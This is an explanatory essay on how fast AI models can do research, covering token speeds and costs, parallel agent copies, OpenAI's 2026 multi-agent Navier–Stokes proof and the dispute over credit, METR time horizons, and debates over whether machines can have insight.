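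*Speculative decoding* speeds up generation by using a method that needs little compute to guess the next several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. Epoch AI finds that this can double the speed with no loss of quality and no extra cost. Davies and colleagues think that speeds above 10,000 tokens a second will need further changes of this sort, smaller models, or shorter texts.

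These limits apply to writing. A model can read much faster than it writes because it already has all the tokens of the text and can process them in parallel. It can read a 20,000-token paper in seconds, while a person reading 250 words a minute would take about an hour.

### The price of speed

Once a chip has fetched a weight, it can use it for many users' tokens before fetching the next. Companies therefore serve users in batches, as *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on faster inference, explains. A larger batch produces more tokens in total, but each user gets them more slowly. Davies and colleagues calculated the extremes for Llama 3 405B on the same 128 chips:

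| Length of each user's text | Users served | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 1 | 776 | 776 |
| 4,000 tokens | about 12,000 | 28 | 337,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 1 | 743 | 743 |
| 128,000 tokens | about 380 | 42 | 16,000 |

With short texts, making one user's copy 28 times faster costs more than 400 times as much per token. With long texts, making it 18 times faster costs about 22 times as much. The difference arises because the chips must also store and read the data the model computes from each user's text, which can't be shared between users. A copy working on a research problem is likely to be processing a long text, so the increase in cost for research may be closer to the lower figure.

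Moderate increases in speed cost much less. Fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 gives up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price per token, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A company with a fixed number of chips still has to choose between a few fast AI researchers and many slow ones. The right choice depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence, which is why some growth models give more weight to the speed of researchers than to their number.

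### Speeds in 2026

| Model and service | Output tokens per second | Compared with a person's 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 45–49 | 11–12 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 55–69 | 14–17 times |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | up to about 370 | up to about 90 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to about 190 times |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | about 245 times |

The range for Fable 5.1 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. The figure for Astra Ultrafast is an estimate based on the standard speed and the "up to 8x" speedup in Harris (2026), *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol runs at up to 14 times its standard speed on Cerebras hardware. VentureBeat reported the speed of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, in May.

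Cerebras gets these speeds by keeping the weights beside the parts of the chip that use them. Each chip can read its memory at 21 million gigabytes a second, about 5,000 times the rate that Davies and colleagues assume for an ordinary chip. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one chip, so each chip holds some of the layers and passes its result to the next. The model runs only 14 times faster even though the memory is thousands of times faster, so most of the remaining 1.3 milliseconds per token evidently goes on something other than reading weights.

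### How fast people are

Fairly fast speech, at about 180 words a minute, is four tokens a second, and reading at 250 words a minute is between five and six. Ten tokens a second is 450 words a minute, a speed at which few people read carefully. Epoch AI recalls that companies used to consider a model fast enough if it wrote at that rate, which was supposedly human reading speed.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister tried to measure people's speed in a way that doesn't depend on words. They estimated how much information per second affects what a person does in activities such as typing and memory tasks, and usually got around 10 *bits* a second, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that the typing estimate multiplies the number of characters per second by how unpredictable each one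 is. A very good typist hits ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second.

By the same calculation, a token carries four or five bits, so a person's 10 bits a second is a little over 2 tokens a second, and GPT-6 Astra's 45 tokens a second is about 200 bits a second. The model is therefore about 20 times as fast, which is not far from its elevenfold advantage over speech.

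*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a higher figure from a study of 17 languages, in which speech carried about 39 bits a second whether people spoke quickly or slowly. It also reports Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the 10-bit limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system. This objection hardly matters for mathematicians, who work by deliberate thought, but it matters more for a surgeon or a chemist doing a delicate experiment.

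A more serious problem is that the measure counts only output. A mathematician who thinks hard for an hour and then writes one line would score close to zero. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* similarly points out that existing estimates all come from people using an ordinary body to do a fixed task. The 10-bit figure may therefore reflect how quickly people can express their thoughts more than how quickly they think. Token counts are a similarly weak measure of a model's thinking, since a model may do useful work inside a single forward pass or write a page of repetition.

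### From tokens to finished work

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and a person writes 4, which makes the model 25 times faster. Suppose also that the model needs five times as many tokens to reach the same result, because it follows more dead ends and checks steps that would be obvious to a person.

1. A problem takes the person 14,400 tokens of thought. At 4 a second, that is one hour.
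2. The model needs 72,000 tokens. At 100 a second, that is 12 minutes.
3. The model's advantage is 60/12, or five.

A model can also work all 168 hours in a week, 4.2 times as many as a person who works perhaps 40. If it is 5 times as fast per hour, it does 5 × 4.2 = 21 times as much of this work in a week. If it needed 25 times as many tokens as the person, it would be no faster during working hours, but would still do 4.2 times as much in a week. The extra hours don't help when someone needs an answer within the same working day.

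The number of tokens does vary this much. Artificial Analysis gives times for GPT-6 Astra on a set of difficult tasks in coding, science and office work. At its lowest effort setting, the model takes 3.1 minutes per task and scores 43. At its highest, it takes 19.2 minutes and scores 57. Its output speed hardly changes, so it must be writing nearly six times as many tokens at the highest setting, about 52,000 per task compared with 9,000. The second-highest setting achieves much of the improvement in about half the time, scoring 55 in 9.4 minutes. A person would need three and a half hours to speak 52,000 tokens, but might need far fewer to do the task.

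New models can also use their speed to think for longer. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5, at its highest setting, took over 36 minutes per task on a test of office work, compared with 24 for Opus 4.8. In simulations by OpenAI, however, GPT-6 Astra took less time than GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve operating a computer and scored higher. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75.

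### People and models against the same clock

Competitions allow a direct comparison because contestants have a fixed time limit. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the AI system AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved, while contestants had four and a half hours for three problems. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit. That July, an OpenAI model came second to a Polish programmer, Przemysław Dębiak, in a ten-hour programming contest in Tokyo.

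Research tasks take longer, and an early lead on them can be misleading. In OpenAI's 2025 PaperBench test, AI systems and people with doctoral-level training in machine learning tried to reproduce the results of published papers. OpenAI's o1 was ahead for the first 24 hours, mainly because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour while the people were still reading. It then improved very little. After 48 hours, the people had met 41.4% of the requirements on three papers, and o1 had met 26.6%. The evaluator METR found the same pattern in late 2024. The best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for a machine-learning problem, but the experts were slightly ahead when both had eight.

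How much faster those older systems were than people therefore depended on the length of the task, and on the longest tasks the systems never caught up with people. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days, so the task length at which people overtake the AI, where they still do, is presumably much longer now.

Two other studies from 2025 measured the time taken to complete whole tasks. Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared AI agents with human professionals on tasks such as data analysis, engineering and writing. The agents took 88% less time, making them about eight times faster, but their work was worse. OpenAI's GDPval test used professional tasks that took experts about seven hours on average. Models produced answers roughly 100 times faster, counting only the time they were running. When OpenAI included the time for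 an expert to check each answer and redo the bad ones, the models' advantage fell to less than twofold. This extra work would take less time with a model that made fewer mistakes, so the gain depends at least as much on reliability as on tokens per second.

### Where faster thinking saves time

Speed helps most with a long chain of reasoning that needs no outside input, such as a proof. It also helps a lot in programming, where an agent writes code, runs a test that takes seconds, reads the result and decides what to change. Harris notes that a faster response matters most in repeated loops like this.

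Cerebras has tested how much sooner a model finishes complete tasks when it generates tokens faster. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast can write up to 14 times as fast as the standard version, but it finished a sample of GDPval tasks only 5.6 times faster. On questions from a very hard exam, where nearly all the time goes on reasoning, it was 6.9 times faster. Cerebras was testing its own product, so the true gains may be smaller. If the model wrote 14 times faster throughout, a GDPval task that used to take 100 minutes must have included about 88 minutes of writing, which fell to about 6, while the other 12 minutes or so stayed the same. Even instant output would have made such a task less than nine times faster.

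Twelve minutes in a hundred is a small share by laboratory standards. A chemist who thinks for an hour and then waits six hours for a reaction would save only a seventh of the time by thinking infinitely fast. Waiting for programs to run can limit AI research just as much. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) mostly expected the running time of experiments to be the main constraint even if their colleagues thought 30 times faster.

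OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. It expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in a working day. That should work where the model's own searching and analysis took up most of the night, but Ultrafast won't shorten a program that needs eight hours on a fixed set of chips.

The faster a model works, the more work it could have done in the time it spends waiting for people. If the model in the example above sends a colleague a question at 5 pm and waits until 9 am the next day for a reply, it loses 16 hours, in which it could have done two weeks of a person's work.

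## Many copies and long work on one problem

A person takes about 25 years from birth to become a research mathematician, and each additional mathematician takes just as long. Once a company has trained an expert AI model, it can start a thousand more copies the same afternoon if it has enough computing power to run them.

The chips that trained a model can run it afterwards, so the size of a training run gives a rough idea of how many copies could run at once. Nesov's 2026 frontier model processes about 160 trillion tokens in three months of training, or about 20 million a second. Running a model takes a third as much computing per token as training it, so the same chips could in principle generate 60 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies at 60 tokens a second each. The real number would be well below this, since chips do arithmetic less efficiently when generating text than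 when training.

Developers can also copy a model halfway through a job. A mathematician who sees several ways to continue a proof has to pick one and perhaps come back to the others later. A model's working state is mostly the text in its context, so a developer can start ten copies from the same half-finished proof and have each try a different way to continue.

### When attempts add up

The simplest way to use a thousand copies is to give them all the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%.

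That sum assumes every problem is equally hard for the model, whereas a measured success rate of 0.1% is usually an average. Suppose instead that half of the problems are completely beyond the model and the other half have a 0.2% chance per attempt. The average is the same, but repeated attempts turn out very differently:

| Attempts per problem | Solved if every problem has a 0.1% chance | Solved if half have a 0.2% chance and half have none |
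|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 3,000 | 95% | just under 50% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

At 100 attempts the columns are almost the same, so a developer can't tell from good early results whether more copies will keep helping. The last column never exceeds 50%, however many attempts are made. In Vinge's example of a dog that thinks for a thousand years, *p* is zero, so the extra time doesn't help.

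Existing models gain a lot from repeated attempts when a program can check the results. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. They also gave a small model 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of competition mathematics problems, and it solved more than 95% of them at least once. But without an answer key, someone has to pick the correct answer out of the 10,000. Choosing by majority vote or with another model gave the correct answer for only about 41% of the problems, and going from 100 attempts to 10,000 barely changed that.

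Repeated attempts need a way to recognise success, and it has to be very reliable when successes are rare. If 1,000 attempts contain one correct proof and a checker wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones, it will pass about ten bad proofs along with the good one. Running ten times as many attempts doesn't improve that ratio, because it also produces ten times as many bad proofs. The proof checker Lean rejects invalid proofs, which is a large part of why this method has done so well in mathematics. A biologist with 1,000 proposed mechanisms for a disease has to test them in a laboratory, which can't be copied as an AI system can.

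The attempts must also differ from one another. Copies of a model share all its habits and blind spots, whereas human mathematicians have each had a different education. Two copies given the same prompt differ only through some randomness in how each picks its next token. If each approach has one chance in a thousand of working, 1,000 copies that try 1,000 different approaches have about a 63% chance of success, but if they try only 20, the chance is about 2%. Developers can vary the prompts, the tools or the models themselves, but it is hard to know how much variety this adds.

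### Dividing a problem among agents

Copies can also divide a problem and share what they find, if the problem can be split. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, where one agent can study revenue while another studies costs, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than one agent. On a planning task in which each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than one agent, because communicating took effort that a single agent would have spent on the plan. Current models are much better than the ones in that experiment, so the percentages are out of date, but better models don't make a sequential task easier to split.

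Communication also gets harder as teams grow. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and 10,000 agents make about 50 million. If every agent read everything the others wrote, it would have no time to do anything else, so a large team needs groups, summaries and some way of deciding what is worth passing on. (The economics of adding more and more parallel researchers has its own formula, which belongs with the models of research speed.)

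### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the largest test of this approach so far.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* any force from outside. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the forces on it. Engineers use the equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time, a breakdown that mathematicians call a *singularity* or *blow-up*. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven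 Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

The institute's official description has four versions of the problem, and proving any one of them wins the prize. In versions A and B, the fluid's motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts. In versions C and D, the motion can break down under a smooth force, either in unlimited space (C) or in a space that repeats periodically (D). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and it forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out. The vortex's core shrinks and speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

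One can easily find a force that produces a given motion by choosing *u* and *p* first and then calculating *f* from the equation. It is hard to choose a motion whose speed becomes infinite while the leftover force stays smooth, because the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms must all become enormous and cancel almost exactly.

The result leaves open whether a viscous fluid can blow up with no force acting on it. But the institute's description allows a smooth force, so the proof settles the problem as written.

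OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones, along with some other problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message only agents in their own group. Different groups got different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite.

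The agents also got some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and, to OpenAI's surprise, found a blow-up with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the others, gave them the Euler result, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.

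After the groups had explored different approaches for a while, the staff shared insights between them. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote new prompts from them. A group that had received one of these prompts found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

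The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, or about three an hour from each agent, so the agents evidently spent most of their effort working alone. Across all the problems, agents sent 4.9 million messages and wrote 300 billion tokens.

It is hard to say how much the 10,000 copies contributed, because nobody ran the same problem with 1,000 agents for comparison and the model improved during the run. The Euler result suggests that a hundred copies could already do a great deal. The other five Millennium problems were not solved during the run, but this is weak evidence that they were beyond the model, because OpenAI took agents off them partway through and the Riemann hypothesis was solved in November.

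### The dispute over credit and data

The rumours concerned the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic. They had worked on related problems for most of a year, with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They announced it just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours ahead of OpenAI, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Buckmaster said leaks had forced them to publish before the papers were fit to read.

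OpenAI acknowledges that the pair came first on the forced Euler problem, but claims the Navier–Stokes result for its own system. Buckmaster said that in private talks, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and also threatened Buckmaster's career. In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that rewrite. He apologised for asking why anyone would risk their career over unfounded accusations. No independent body has examined either account.

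The question about training data matters more for what the run shows about AI. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and Buckmaster asked whether the new model had trained on them. He was suspicious because OpenAI's proof used a smooth force, as he and Alpöge had chosen to do, and he said almost nobody else he knew of was working on that approach. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that the proofs differ significantly. It accepts that its models might have learned something from the pair's sessions, with identifying details removed, but thinks this unlikely.

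The shared route may have an innocent explanation, because both groups built on published work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid had shown how to combine an infinite series of smooth fluid motions into one that blows up. Their method needed a rough force, and the remaining step was to make it work with a smooth one. Quanta Magazine reports that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story.

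If the drafts did leak into training, the agents started closer to the answer than OpenAI believed. They would still have had to finish the work, because the pair had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Nobody disputes that the rumour gave the agents an advantage. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where hearing that a flaw exists can now be enough for someone's agents to find it. Mathematicians usually have to decide whether to spend years on a problem without knowing that anyone can solve it.

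How much people contributed is also disputed. Bubeck wrote to Alpöge that the proof had come "with very little human input", but Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's staff clearly chose the problems, moved the agents and arranged the sharing. But Bubeck says none of them had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so the mathematics probably came from the agents and from what they had read.

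### The run in human time

The numbers convert as follows:

1. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours make 880,000 hours, or about 100 agent-years. This is an upper figure, because The Pioneer reports that the effort grew from roughly 100 agents.
2. At a person's 4 tokens a second, 130 billion tokens would take about 1,000 years of nonstop thought.
3. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,500 years, or some 110 careers of 40 years each.

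If the model needs five times as many tokens as a person to make the same progress, the estimate drops from 110 careers to about 22. Either way, the work was not expensive. OpenAI's executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share is $6.5 million, or about $58,000 for each of the 110 careers.

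But these careers all took place at once. The average agent wrote about 13 million tokens, which would take a person five or six months of working time. Agents could build on each other's results, but any sequence of ideas still had to fit within 88 hours.

Running lifetimes one after another would take much longer than running them in parallel. A 40-year career at 4 tokens a second is about 1.15 billion tokens. One copy of GPT-6 Astra, writing at its standard speed of 45 tokens a second, would need nearly ten months to produce that many. At 750 tokens a second, about the fastest speed OpenAI offers, it would need 18 days, and a thousand careers in a row would take 49 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse write of AI systems staying on one problem for thousands of lifetimes, but at today's speeds most of those lifetimes would have to run in parallel.

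### What consecutive lifetimes would need

Even one career's worth of work done in sequence requires more memory than models have, since it would fill a million-token context more than 1,100 times. Agents cope by writing notes and summaries, but each summary leaves things out, and the agent has to guess what will matter later. If each round of summarising kept 95% of what would turn out to be useful, about half would remain after 13 rounds, roughly the number of times an average agent in the Navier–Stokes run would have filled such a context. After 100 rounds, less than 1% would remain. Real notes preserve more than this because an agent can leave important files untouched, but a discarded idea is usually lost.

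Errors build up in much the same way. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and one wrong step ruins the result, an agent has an even chance of finishing about 690 steps. Making errors ten times rarer, or catching and repairing nine out of ten, raises that to about 6,900, so an agent that checks its work can go much further than its raw accuracy suggests. But Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models became more likely to make mistakes when their context already contained mistakes, and that larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned before each step largely avoided the problem.

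The best-known measure of models' progress is METR's *time horizon*. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long it took the people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may need only 20 minutes for a task that takes people ten hours. It won't necessarily do good work for longer than those 20 minutes.

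Horizons have grown very fast. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. In January she had predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. METR published its latest results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

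A 40-year career is about 2,000 working weeks, or 11 doublings of one week. If the trend continued, models would reach a career-long horizon in early 2030. There are several reasons to doubt that date.

The measurements are weakest where tasks are longest. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, only 31 of the 228 were estimated to take people eight hours or more. The 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

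How much harder a task gets when its length is multiplied also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody knows how difficulty grows between tasks that take a week and tasks that take a career, and it could rise faster or more slowly than it has so far.

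The most serious problem is that a program can score the results of METR's main tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. For the November update, METR tried some tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the results. Models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

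The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar point with internal company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time in real work with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Some of the difference may come from how each company counts success, but ordinary company work is also messier than a test, and a decades-long research project would be messier still.

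### Returns to longer thinking

A model that could work for a thousand years would also have to keep making progress. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the contest mathematics score of o1, its first reasoning model, rose by roughly the same amount each time the computing used for thinking doubled. If that pattern held, extending the work from one lifetime to a thousand would add only about ten such improvements, and the last would take about 500 lifetimes.

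Scores on a fixed test can flatten faster than that. GPT-6 Astra gained only two points from the last doubling of its time per task. This is partly because the easier tasks run out, and the two points may greatly understate the value of solving one more very hard problem. Longer thinking can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) constructed tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, for instance because irrelevant details in the question distracted them.

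People stuck on a problem usually go and learn something. AlphaProof gained more from training on variants of a hard problem than from searching longer for a proof of the original, so one way to keep returns from diminishing is to update the model as it works. The Navier–Stokes agents got some of this benefit when OpenAI switched them to a better version of the model.

### Two projects that ran for weeks

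The longest successful efforts by teams of agents have been *formalisations*, translations of a known proof into a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents finished the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

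People are very slow at this work. Georges Gonthier and his colleagues took six years to formalise the odd order theorem, which is an early part of the same classification and had a 255-page original proof. They finished in 2012 and had far less groundwork to build on than Axiom's agents did.

Formalisation suits many copies unusually well. The published proof already breaks the job into thousands of smaller statements. Once a statement has been written in Lean, one agent can use it while another is still proving it, so much of the work can be done in parallel. Lean rejects bad proofs, which keeps their errors from spreading to the rest of the project, and agents can look up checked results in a growing file instead of keeping them in context. This solves most of the problems with memory and errors, but only because mathematicians had already found the proof.

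Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, mostly in secret, before he announced a proof in 1993. He had to find the proof, so comparing his seven years with Anthropic's 11 days is a poor way to judge the speed of discovery. The 88 hours on Navier–Stokes are a fairer comparison. Those agents had a method to build on and a rumour that it worked, but Wiles also built on other people's work. Checkers soon found a gap in his proof, which Lean would have exposed at once. He and Richard Taylor took about another year to repair it, using an approach that Wiles had abandoned about three years earlier.

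## Can a machine have insight? The arguments

In September 1994 Wiles suddenly saw that what had made his main method fail was what a method he had abandoned needed. Most people would call that insight, and many doubt that a machine could have it. Nobody can observe a flash of understanding in Wiles or in a machine, so a useful definition of insight has to depend on something other people can check.

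*Insight*, in that sense, means representing a problem in a new way that makes a short solution possible. Suppose someone cuts two opposite corner squares off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements one by one would take far too long. But every domino covers one black and one white square, and opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work. A tester can give a solver unfamiliar problems of this kind and see whether it finds a representation that helps in the way the colours do here.

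A person or system has *intuition* if it can make quick judgements that it can't fully justify but that are right more often than chance. One can test for this by recording a judgement before doing the work, then comparing it with the result. Tong and colleagues' model has some intuition by this definition, at least about citations, because it usually picked the more cited of two papers.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined *creativity* as the ability to produce ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. She separated ideas that are new to the person from ideas that are new to the world. Research needs ideas that are new to the world, but someone who works out an old theorem unaided shows much the same ability.

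### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Boden described three ways of reaching a new idea.

- **Combining known ideas.** Swanson did this when he connected papers on fish oil with papers on Raynaud's disease.
- **Exploring a space of ideas**, which means finding something new that existing rules already allow. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to work out where an unseen planet must be to disturb Uranus as it did. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position.
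- **Changing the space.** Le Verrier tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also departs slightly from Newton's predictions, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. There is no Vulcan. Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

It can be hard to tell whether someone has changed the space. In 1887 an experiment failed to detect the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shorten as they move through it, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts. Einstein offered a different framework in 1905. Both men used the same formulas for converting one observer's measurements into another's. An AI system that produced only the formulas could be in either man's position, so a tester would have to ask it what the formulas meant.

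In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. In July 2026 they could name AI contributions of the first two types but none of the third, though they see no fundamental limit on AI creativity. Most of the arguments below are about whether machines can change the space of ideas they work in.

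### Recognition, trial and selection

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that intuition is nothing more than recognition. In 1973 he and William Chase showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master put about 16 pieces back correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly any better than the beginner. Masters evidently do better on real positions because they have learned tens of thousands of patterns, not because they have better memories in general. A familiar pattern brings a good move to mind before they have calculated anything.

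If Simon was right, intuition comes from practice, and an AI system can get far more practice than a person where practice is available. Shalyt and colleagues think it is scarce where it matters most, in choosing research questions. They say top physicists have a "gut feeling" for which questions are both deep and answerable but rarely write down how it works, so models have little to learn from. But the physicists can't have had much practice either, since nobody chooses more than a few dozen research problems in a career. Either they learn this skill from very few examples, or they have less of it than their reputations suggest.

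In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell gave an account of discovery that also covers ideas nobody could recognise. He argued that all new knowledge comes from *blind variation and selective retention*. People try things without knowing which will work, and keep the ones that do.

The obvious difficulty is the number of things to try. Simon illustrated it with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. With 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations, a burglar would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If each dial clicks faintly at the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, in about 50 × 10 = 500 attempts. Trial and selection therefore works well where partial success is detectable. The chessboard problem offers no such signal, because an arrangement that covers 60 squares is no closer to a solution than one that covers 50.

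### The argument from possibility

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that there is "no principled reason" AI could not overtake the best people in insight, intuition and creativity. They don't spell the argument out, but it presumably goes like this:

1. Human insight comes from the brain, which is a physical system.
2. Nothing anyone knows about that physical process restricts it to brain cells.
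3. People with similar brains differ enormously in insight, so fairly small differences in wiring or experience can have large effects, and there is no sign that the best person so far was close to a limit.

The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the second step, at least for computers. He argues from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed program could prove, so the brain must use some physical process that a computer can't imitate. Critics usually reply that Gödel's theorem applies to reasoners that never contradict themselves, and mathematicians make mistakes. Nobody has found such a process in the brain, and even if one exists, engineers might be able to build a machine that uses it.

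For the third step, MacAskill and Moorhouse point to citations and to the high salaries of exceptional researchers. Citations probably exaggerate the differences between researchers, because famous scientists get cited partly for being famous. Chess is a cleaner example. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game against the rest of the world, in which tens of thousands of people voted on moves suggested by four world-class players.

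They also compare Einstein and the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan with graduate students who could calculate about as well. Ramanujan had little formal training. He learned much of his mathematics from a book that listed some 5,000 results, mostly without proofs, and went on to produce thousands of his own. This fits Simon's account of intuition quite well. Ramanujan also made confident claims about prime numbers that turned out to be false, so he still needed someone to check his work.

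The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. If Ramanujan's advantage over the students had nothing to do with calculating ability, giving a computer more of that ability may not produce a mathematician like him.

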